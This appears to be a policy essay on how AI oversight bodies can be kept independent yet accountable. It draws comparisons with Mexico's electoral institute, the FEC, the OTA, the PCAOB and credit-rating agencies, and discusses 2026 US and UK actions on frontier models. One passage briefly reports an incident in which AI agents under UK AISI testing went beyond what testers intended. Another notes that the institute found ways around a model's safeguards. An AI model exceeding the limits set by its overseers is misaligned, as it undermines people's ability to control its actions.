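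The search for a permanent successor shows how a supermajority rule can leave a post without a permanent holder. Melgar's *Blanca Cruz podría quedarse en presidencia provisional del INE indefinidamente* (2026) reports that Ricardo Monreal, Morena's leader in the lower house, hoped to fill the post by 10 December if he could persuade three opposition parties. Later in November he said that the deputies would wait for a ruling from the electoral court and vote by the end of January 2027, according to unomásuno's *Diputados y consejeros a favor de nombrar titular del INE hasta 2027* (2026). The country holds midterm elections in June 2027.

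Four former presidents of the institute called for the choice to be made by consensus. One of them, Lorenzo Córdova, argued that Morena would gain most from a trusted referee because, as the majority party, it needs others to believe its victories are genuine (Gómez, *Urgen expresidentes del INE relevo y por consenso*, 2026). But a deputy warned that Morena could set the selection procedure by simple majority. A party with that power may prefer another lottery to a compromise.

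López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, has failed to change the wider electoral system. In March 2026 a majority of the lower house voted for her constitutional reform, which would have cut parties' funding and changed how some legislators win their seats. By AS/COA's count, it fell 71 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The opposition could not have stopped the bill alone, but two small parties allied with Morena also voted against it because they expected to lose seats under the changes, according to Mexico News Daily's *Time for plan B*. The two-thirds rule blocked the reform by giving the government's own partners a veto. Sheinbaum plans to try again after the 2027 elections.

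### The Federal Election Commission

Congress created the FEC after the Watergate scandal and wanted to prevent presidents from using campaign finance law against opponents. The even party split does that, but critics have long complained that it also causes deadlock, because commissioners from one party can block cases against their own side, and often do. In 2019 and 2021 House Democrats passed bills to replace the six commissioners with five, no more than two from each party. Republicans objected that the president would pick the fifth and so control the commission. Both sides had a point, since preventing deadlock also makes it easier for a board to make partisan decisions.

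The even split did not keep the Federal Election Commission (FEC) working. In early 2025 one Republican commissioner resigned, President Trump fired the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, and a second Republican resigned, leaving the FEC without the four members it needs for a quorum. A third Republican left that autumn to run for Congress, which left only two Democrats. An even board gives each party some protection from the other, but this one could not protect either from a president who dismissed a member and was slow to nominate replacements.

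By December 2026 the commission had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, so delay helps anyone who broke the rules. The agency also estimated that departing employees had taken some 229 years of institutional knowledge with them in a single financial year. The remaining staff still published campaign finance reports and flagged excessive donations.

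Republicans seem to have ended the delay because they were about to lose control of the Senate. Trump's two Republican nominees got no hearing until after the November midterms, in which Democrats won a majority that takes over in January. Former Republican commissioners warned Senate leaders that the Democrats could then block Trump's nominees "indefinitely", Greenwood writes in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (2026). On 7 December the Senate was about to vote on both nominees, and Republicans had enough seats to confirm them.

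With two members from each party, the commission could meet again, but every important decision would still need four votes, so any one commissioner could stop a case. On a full board, stopping one takes three commissioners. Filling the two remaining seats would make agreement easier, and would require the president to nominate at least one person who is not a Republican.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

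For more than two decades, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology. It answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties. According to the American Institute of Physics's *On the Edge* (1995), the office had about 190 employees and a budget of $22 million, and it issued some 50 publications a year. The budget was about one dollar in every 70,000 of federal spending.

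Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and cutting Congress's own staff was an obvious first step. By March 1995, Connie Mack, the Republican senator who chaired the subcommittee for Congress's budget, intended to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The House narrowly voted to keep some of the money, with help from Republicans who valued the office, but the Senate refused. The OTA closed at the end of September 1995. A Harvard report, *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), calls the saving "largely symbolic".

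Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment said its work was slow. A major study often took two years, by which time Congress might already have voted. Defenders replied that careful outside review took time and that Congress faced questions about energy, weapons or medicine year after year. Other critics called the office's work superfluous. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, found that members had worried about duplication even before the office existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the alternatives critics named in 1995 included universities, the National Academies and Congress's own audit office. None of these combined technical staff with a board of legislators from both parties, as the office did.

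The charge of bias dated from the 1980s, when the office published studies sceptical of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Some conservatives also remembered the early influence of Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat. Defenders could answer that Republicans held half the seats on the board and had approved the studies. That answer mattered to the few legislators who knew how the board worked, but carried less weight with members who had never dealt with the office. Some Republicans, such as Senator Charles Grassley, did defend the office.

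Democrats and Republicans each held six seats on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, but they did not use its services equally. Most of its studies began with a request from a committee chair, according to a fact sheet from FAI, an American think tank. Democrats had chaired every House committee for the 40 years before 1995, so few House Republicans that year had ever ordered a study, and more than 70 of them had only just arrived. The Congressional Budget Office has no such board, but members of both parties need its cost estimates for their bills, which probably helped it more than an evenly split board would have.

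Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA. It could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board, but it has not done so in the three decades since the office closed.

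## The case for many overseers, private and public

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment with a single budget, and people who favour many overseers conclude that a single body is too easy to shut down. They would spread AI oversight across private auditors, non-profit evaluators, several American states and several countries, so that no government could end it alone. Having overseers in more than one country already helped a little in 2026, when the British institute kept testing American models and publishing results after the American AI centre stopped releasing reports.

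Suppose each of three bodies has a 30% chance of ceasing to function within ten years. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3%. But they may share a weakness, such as needing the same company's permission to test its models. If there is a 20% chance that a single event stops all three from functioning, the chance of losing all three is at least 20%, and adding a fourth body with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. The case for many overseers therefore depends less on their number than on how much they differ in funding, legal basis and means of access.

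### An industry-funded body on the Wall Street model

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal on 14 July 2026. He wants to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers pay for and must obey. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises FINRA. An AI version would still be a single body, but politicians would not control its budget.

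At first, developers would voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, and taking part would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, 2026). If the tests uncovered major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026).

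Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, preferred a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, which could block releases from the day it opened (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Other rivals of Hassabis, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, praised the FINRA idea. 杨, in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构*, links the idea's appeal to the government's improvised orders that June, when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI had to change one of its models. Companies' support for their future regulator warrants some suspicion, but they can also honestly prefer a strict examiner to an unpredictable one.

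Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes how, within days of Hassabis's proposal, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would answer to the SEC, and the president can now probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will. Congress could not easily make the body independent of the SEC, because private bodies with public powers need a public supervisor. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a member before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

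In August officials circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hassabis had hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, but it did not exist by early December.

The administration chose a voluntary accord instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, signed it on 29 September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they later agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety and hire an outside auditor. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

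Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring the firm that designed its safety controls to check one small part of them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

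The internal teams will need protection too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the board was leaving. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) suggests giving a developer's safety staff the protections of an independent agency, including limits on dismissal and a separate fund for their work, but thinks that even this would not replace outside regulation.

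### Designs that separate payment from judgement

Nguyen and colleagues worry less about the legal form of a new body than about who pays for each part of its work. Nguyen was formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the federal standards agency on AI. They would separate three jobs:

- Writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". No money from AI companies should pay for this, or the companies would influence the rules they have to meet.
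- Building shared test equipment and software. The companies can pay for this, and it would make different evaluators' results comparable.
- Running the evaluations. Institutions with a record of public service would do this. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute its experience with classified work and a civil-rights group its knowledge of privacy.

Each company would promise money and access together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Access would include models that the company uses only internally. This is better than the current practice of deciding on access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. But the evaluators would still receive company money, and without a law, a company might break the agreement and accept the bad publicity.

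AI developers currently choose their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearing house that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign a firm to each audit. It argues, partly from *Slaughter*, that if presidents can control federal agencies, technical judgements are safer with private auditors whom a federal office only supervises. A president could still abuse the office by withdrawing accreditation from a firm that published unwelcome results. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit manage a common fund to pay qualified assessors.

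Good evidence for this approach comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much assignment alone contributed. Repeating a pollution measurement is also much easier than repeating a test of an AI model.

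Other proposals rely on competition. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark suggested that a government should set the result it wants and license private firms to achieve it, each with its own methods. Developers would have to hire one of these firms. Hadfield and Clark expect the firms to keep up with the technology better than a ministry could. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would choose among the licensed firms.

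Under one draft bill, states would license "independent verification organisations" to audit large developers twice a year, according to the software vendor Airia's *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit*. The verifiers could not have a direct business relationship with the developer, but the draft hardly explains what they would examine.

AVERI, a non-profit that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in 2026, has proposed four assurance levels to show how deep an audit goes. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors would check continuously and use methods that work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. Publishing the level would help customers distinguish a week of tests from a year of access to confidential records.

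*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a research institute whose donors would have no influence over it. The institute would have 14 resident scholars and an endowment of $250 million, mostly from AI companies. Donors could not take the money back, sit on the board or veto research. The institute would study whether the companies' safety frameworks restrain them, but it would not test models, so no company could punish it by withdrawing access.

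Wallsten bases this design on how other institutions failed. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 although donors were still willing to fund it, and groups that depend on industry money tend to seek consensus. Wallsten also counts the renamed British AI institute as a failure, but its later history does not support this. The endowment looks a little small, because spending $12 million a year would use 4.8% of it. With inflation at 3%, the investments would have to earn almost 8% a year to keep their value.

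| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers | Nobody, since there is only one |
| September 2026 accord | The developer under audit | The developer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Neutral funders for standards; developers for equipment and part of the rest | Not settled; public-interest institutions would coordinate the work |
| Federation of American Scientists | Developers, through a common fee | The clearing house |
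| Hadfield and Clark's licensed firms | The developer under audit | The developer, from a list of licensed firms |
| Wallsten's institute | Donors, once | Its trustees, who appoint the scholars |

### What states and the European Union already require

Some of this oversight is already law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It will also require them to publish safety frameworks, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

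Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. California's legislature had passed one in 2024 in a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

The European Union has the strongest powers, and they do not depend on a developer's goodwill or on American politics. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

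A president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general or cut the budget of an office in Brussels. But the American part of this system is less varied than it looks. Democrats govern California, New York and Illinois, so their laws are likely to have the same opponents, and a single federal statute could override all three.

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, since an executive order cannot repeal them. Obernolte and Trahan's draft package of June 2026 pairs its ban on many state laws with a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, so it would replace some of the state rules it removes (U.S. House of Representatives,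 *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The risk is that the federal government would then be the only American enforcer. Congress has all of 2027 to act before Illinois requires its first audit.

### When the client pays the checker

For decades, company auditors and credit-rating agencies have been paid by the clients they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. It could have lost both by refusing to approve Enron's accounts. Andersen approved them although Enron was hiding large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

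Andersen collapsed the next year, after staff had shredded Enron documents and clients had left. In theory, fear of such a collapse should keep auditors honest, because their business depends on their reputation. But the partners who served Enron gained from keeping it happy, and most of the firm's 85,000 employees had nothing to do with the account.

Andersen had more than one overseer. The accounting profession had its own oversight board, and the big firms reviewed one another's methods. Deloitte's review of Andersen, released a month after Enron's bankruptcy, was favourable. A firm that will soon be reviewed by one competitor has little reason to be harsh with another.

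Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage-backed bonds could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it.

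Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied how competition from Fitch, a smaller agency, affected ratings by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In industries where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less useful for predicting defaults. This is a problem for any plan in which licensed AI auditors compete for developers' business.

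Congress came close to changing who picks the rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new complex security, similar to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for assigning AI auditors. The final law only told the SEC to study the matter and consider such a system, and the SEC never set one up. Large agencies and issuers both benefit from the existing arrangement, and AI developers and their favourite auditors may soon benefit from a similar one.

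### The public supervisor of auditors

Congress responded to the fraud at Enron, and an even larger one at the telecoms company WorldCom, by putting a public supervisor above the accounting firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Senate passed 99 to 0 in 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine or ban auditors. Brokers and publicly traded companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee that does not depend on what its inspectors find.

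The same law stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit. The company still pays its auditor, but the law gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor checks.

The inspections seem to have improved audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors in countries that allowed the board's inspections with those in countries that blocked them. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. But inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, down from 46% the year before, though they deliberately choose risky audits to examine.

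The PCAOB also proved open to capture. Former employees who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Congress had tried to protect the board's members from dismissal by letting only the SEC remove them, and only for stated faults. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down this protection by five votes to four but left the board and its powers in place. Since then each change of party in the White House has brought new leadership. Jay Clayton, who now chairs Trump's AI task force, replaced the entire board in 2017 as chair of the SEC. Under President Biden, the SEC removed the board's chair in 2021 and replaced most of the other members. In July 2025 Trump's SEC chair, Paul Atkins, asked Erica Williams, who had since become the board's chair, to resign, and she did.

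The board also narrowly escaped abolition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have closed the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Investor groups and Democrats objected, but the clause was dropped because the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that it had too little to do with the budget to pass by simple majority.

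In January 2026 the SEC appointed a retired partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young as the board's chair and filled three other seats. It also approved a budget about 9% below the previous year's and cut the chair's pay by roughly half. Some of this was defensible, since the chair had earned more than $670,000 a year and a body that supervises auditors needs people who understand auditing. The board still inspects audit firms, but the party in power can change how strict those inspections are without repealing any law.

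An AI clearing house would probably face the same pressure. The accounting firms kept working through every change at the PCAOB, so private auditors can outlast an attack on their supervisor. But without a strict supervisor, they again have little to counter the influence of the clients who pay them.

### Access, lenient auditors and missing defenders

Guaranteed funding does not give overseers access to the AI systems they evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI evaluator quoted in fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, says that repeatable tests are very hard when a company has not built the means to run them. Outside evaluators can then only try to provoke failures, or test individual components and guess how they behave together. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's expanded access for outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.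 A legal right to information, like the European Commission's, would address this problem better than another voluntary agreement.

Nguyen and colleagues expect any body that can test every leading model before release to become a prime target for spies, so wider access would give spies more targets. Tests for biological or cyber weapons also require secrets that governments rarely share with private firms. It therefore makes sense to leave the most sensitive tests to a few public institutes and to spread the rest, such as checks on whether a company follows its own safety framework, more widely.

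Lenient auditors are a problem even if nobody is corrupt. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one auditor's tests by mistake, and the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. A developer that can try five auditors and publish only the best result has a 67% chance of getting a pass. If all five had to approve the model, the dangerous model's chance would fall to about 0.03%, but a safe model that passes each auditor's tests 90% of the time would be rejected 41% of the time. Assigning one auditor would avoid both extremes, as would requiring the developer to disclose every auditor it hired and what each of them found.

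A weak audit can be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. California's SB 813, a failed 2025 bill, would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some lawsuits. Under such a law, a developer that found a lenient certifier would gain legal protection as well as good publicity.

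Private evaluators can also become partisan targets. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on AI risk. Such attacks can frighten a non-profit's donors or give developers an excuse to choose another evaluator.

Small evaluators have few people to defend them. Hardly anyone outside the field would notice if a group of 30 testers lost its access to a model. Wallsten argues that a field with so few experts should first build one strong institution, and that others can follow.

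Financial auditors have more dependable allies, because banks and investors want audited accounts before they lend or invest. AI auditors could gain similar allies if insurers refused to cover unaudited developers, or if hospitals and banks required an audit before buying a model. These insurers and buyers would lose money if the audits were worthless, so they would have a reason to object when a developer replaced a strict auditor with a lenient one.

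## The case for keeping oversight under elected leaders

Laws, reputations, party seats and private auditors all limit how much control the winners of the last election have over oversight bodies. Some critics object to this aim because they think deciding which risks a society accepts is a political choice, and voters should be able to remove the people who make it.

### The democratic objection

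The political scientist Robert Dahl made a well-known version of this argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He rejected rule by experts, which he called "guardianship." He argued that technical experts know how nuclear weapons work but have no special moral competence to judge what risks a country should run with them.

Suppose testers find that a new AI model would help doctors save 2,000 lives a year, but also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. That risk averages out to 1,000 deaths a year, so someone who cares only about the average would release the model, while someone who thinks a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate ones might refuse. The testers may be the best people to estimate the numbers, but they have no better claim than anyone else to choose between these two views.

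Experts also have interests and make mistakes. An AI tester may hope for a job at a company under test, and a testing institute can ask for more money if the dangers look large. In 2026 UK AISI had to report an incident in which AI agents went beyond what its testers had intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. That was a responsible reaction, but the institute was investigating itself. Defenders of elected control would point out that Parliament could at least question a minister about the incident.

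Independence can also keep a defeated party's policy in place. When President Roosevelt asked William Humphrey to leave the Federal Trade Commission in 1933, he explained that they disagreed about the commission's policies. Voters had just chosen a new economic programme, and Humphrey, a Republican with five years left in his term, could obstruct it. Similarly, a party might win an election by promising stricter rules for AI, then find that its predecessor had filled the AI regulator's board with opponents of such rules.

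Elected leaders also control money and attention, so a body close to them may achieve more than a legally independent one. For example, Andy Burnham took only a day to read parts of UK AISI's November warning to senior MPs. A separate commission might have waited months for a reply.

### The American theory of a single executive

American supporters of elected control also argue that everyone who exercises executive power should answer to the president, a theory the Supreme Court largely accepted in *Slaughter*. Apart from its legal basis, the theory is an argument about how voters keep control of government. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each can blame the others. In 1789 James Madison told Congress that junior officials should depend on senior ones,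 senior officials on the president, and the president on the community.

The argument has supporters in both parties. Elena Kagan, who worked in Bill Clinton's White House, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that a president who openly directs agencies makes them more energetic and easier for the public to hold accountable. She also accepted that Congress could shield some agencies from the president, and as a Supreme Court justice she joined the dissent in *Slaughter*. A person can think presidential control usually works well without thinking the Constitution always requires it.

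Elections are a crude way to control any single policy. A presidential election combines hundreds of issues in one vote, and few people vote based on a candidate's views on AI testing. A second-term president cannot run again. Hamilton's point about blame holds only if voters can find out what the president decided and why.

### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, takes the democratic objection seriously. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he asks whether central bankers have become too powerful, and when a legislature may hand a task to officials whom politicians cannot easily overrule. Expertise alone does not justify it, he argues, because ministers can take expert advice and still make the decision. Four of his tests matter most here:

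- The legislature can state a clear goal and monitor whether the officials meet it.
- The public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled.
- Politicians who kept the task would have real trouble keeping their promises.
- The officials will not have to make large choices about which groups gain and which lose.

Tucker developed these tests for central banks and regulators, but they can also help to sort the tasks of AI oversight.

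| Test | Setting interest rates | Running elections | Measuring a model's abilities | Forbidding a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal that can be monitored | Yes, an inflation target | Yes, an accurate count | Partly, if other testers can get access | Hardly, since nobody sees the harm a ban prevented |
| Settled preferences | Mostly | Yes for the count, no for rules on who may vote | Mostly | No |
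| Problem of broken promises | Yes | Partly, though bad faith is the greater danger | Yes | Yes |
| No large choices between groups | Mostly | Yes for the count, no for the rules | Mostly | No |

Setting interest rates is the job best suited to an independent body, partly because British politicians kept the most political part of it. Since 1997 the government has set the inflation target, and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate to meet it. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can overrule the Bank, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve. Even so, higher rates hurt borrowers and help savers, and the Bank's large bond purchases after 2008 raised the value of assets that mostly belong to richer people.

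The case for an independent election commission is stronger when it counts votes than when it shapes the rules. Nearly everyone wants an honest count, and observers can check one. But people disagree about which identity documents voters should show, and changing district boundaries can move seats from one party to another. Legislators have a conflict of interest over boundaries, though, so the weaker case for independence there doesn't prove that politicians would do the job better.

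People who want fast releases and people who want slow ones both need to know whether a model can help design a virus. A government would find a promise to publish every test result as hard to keep as a promise of low inflation. Monitoring the testers is harder. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, scientists can test a drug as a fixed compound, but an AI model's behavior depends on further training, how people use it and what it connects to. In some areas, researchers still disagree about how to test for harm.

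An open-ended power to block model releases fails three of the four tests. If a regulator blocks a model, nobody learns whether it would have caused a disaster. A ban may protect people from an attack while delaying a treatment for patients, and it may give a market to the developer's rival. The power passes the fourth test, which still matters because a minister who has promised to stop dangerous models may back down when a large employer threatens to leave.

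The US Food and Drug Administration routinely refuses to approve products, which seems to contradict this result. But Congress told the agency to check that drugs are safe and effective, and decades of clinical trials have produced accepted ways of doing so. The president can also fire the agency's head. An AI regulator would come closer to passing if the legislature gave it a similarly specific rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that enables untrained people to complete certain steps in making a pathogen. The regulator would then apply the legislature's choice, although someone would still have to design a test that people trust.

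### Measuring and deciding

The tests suggest separating measuring from deciding. Measuring covers what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how uncertain those findings are. Elected leaders have a strong claim to decide which risks are worth the benefits and whether to allow a release, but that claim gives them no right to change the measurements.

The Congressional Budget Office already publishes estimates while leaving decisions to Congress. When Congress passed Trump's 2025 tax and spending law despite the office's estimate, supporters of elected control could say the system worked, because voters could compare the decision with the estimate. Under a similar arrangement, a minister could allow the release of an AI model despite a published warning, but would then have to explain why.

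Measurement always involves some value judgments. Testers choose which dangers to look for, and the British institute's choice changed after Peter Kyle told it to leave out bias. They also choose how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. If testers think there is a 10% chance that a model can help with a biological attack, calling it "safe" or "dangerous" involves a view about acceptable risk. Testers can leave more of that choice to politicians by publishing the 10% and the reasons for it, much as weather forecasters give the chance of rain and let people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

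### The Commons committee's proposal

A committee of British MPs proposed a similar division of labour in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends keeping UK AISI as the government's technical expert and giving enforcement to a separate regulator. The committee wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, has 11 members from three parties, including seven from Labour.

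The report identifies ten gaps in British AI oversight. Several concern measurement, such as the lack of a legal right of access to models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that UK AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. Other gaps concern decisions, such as the lack of a definition of acceptable harm and of any authority with a specific power to halt the deployment of a dangerous model. The MPs also want developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

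This plan would remain vulnerable while UK AISI is part of the Cabinet Office. The ministers who decided which risks to accept would also control the funding and jobs of the people who measure those risks. A minister who wanted to allow a release could pressure the testers to understate the danger, and voters might never learn that the minister had chosen to accept it.

The government has not yet published a reply to the report. By convention it has two months, until mid-January 2027. Ministers had committed to little before the report. In September 2026, Narayan wrote to Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne complained after a hearing on 13 October that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided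 how or when to act.

### Direct oversight by the White House

The United States tried something close to direct control by an elected leader in 2026. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" but asked developers to show the government their most powerful models early.

According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to assess how capable a model is at cyberattacks. If the NSA designates the model a "covered frontier model", the developer is expected to give the government access 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". An earlier plan had asked for 90 days, which companies disliked. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a date by which everyone else may use the model.

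The order also ruled out a mandatory licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the resulting ban on foreign users "chaotic". Americans lost access too, and a minister confirmed in a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief that both models were unavailable worldwide. They became available again on 1 July.

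OpenAI soon had to change its plans as well. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and in early July the administration approved a general release. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that a scheme is not really voluntary when a company has just seen what happened to its competitor. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, but the sequence of events supports the argument.

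Parts of this record support elected control. The administration acted quickly on a danger it said was serious, without waiting for Congress, and the models were available again in less than three weeks. It was clear which government was responsible. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A member of the Lords also said that UK AISI had found ways around Fable's safeguards, which is some independent evidence of risk.

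Outsiders could not tell, however, how far the restrictions were a response to that risk. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". If an American testing body had been free to publish its findings on the two models, people could have compared the danger with the government's response to better judge whether the restrictions were a justified emergency measure or an act of revenge.

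The administration finished the detailed rules by 1 August but would not disclose what they contained or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group complained that the executive was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight by Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

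The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. In a letter of 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them:

- The framework itself, seven pages long.
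- A draft of the executive order, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority for the scheme.
- 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of the NSA's tests could help attackers or help developers train models to pass, and the government derived the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. But it is much harder to see why national security requires hiding an entire seven-page description of a voluntary scheme. The letter came four days before the midterm elections, so Americans chose a new Congress without being able to read the rules. When Hamilton argued for a single executive, he assumed that voters could see what they were judging.

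The secrecy also left practical questions unanswered. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, such as Britain's. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models (those anyone can download), including the leading Chinese ones.

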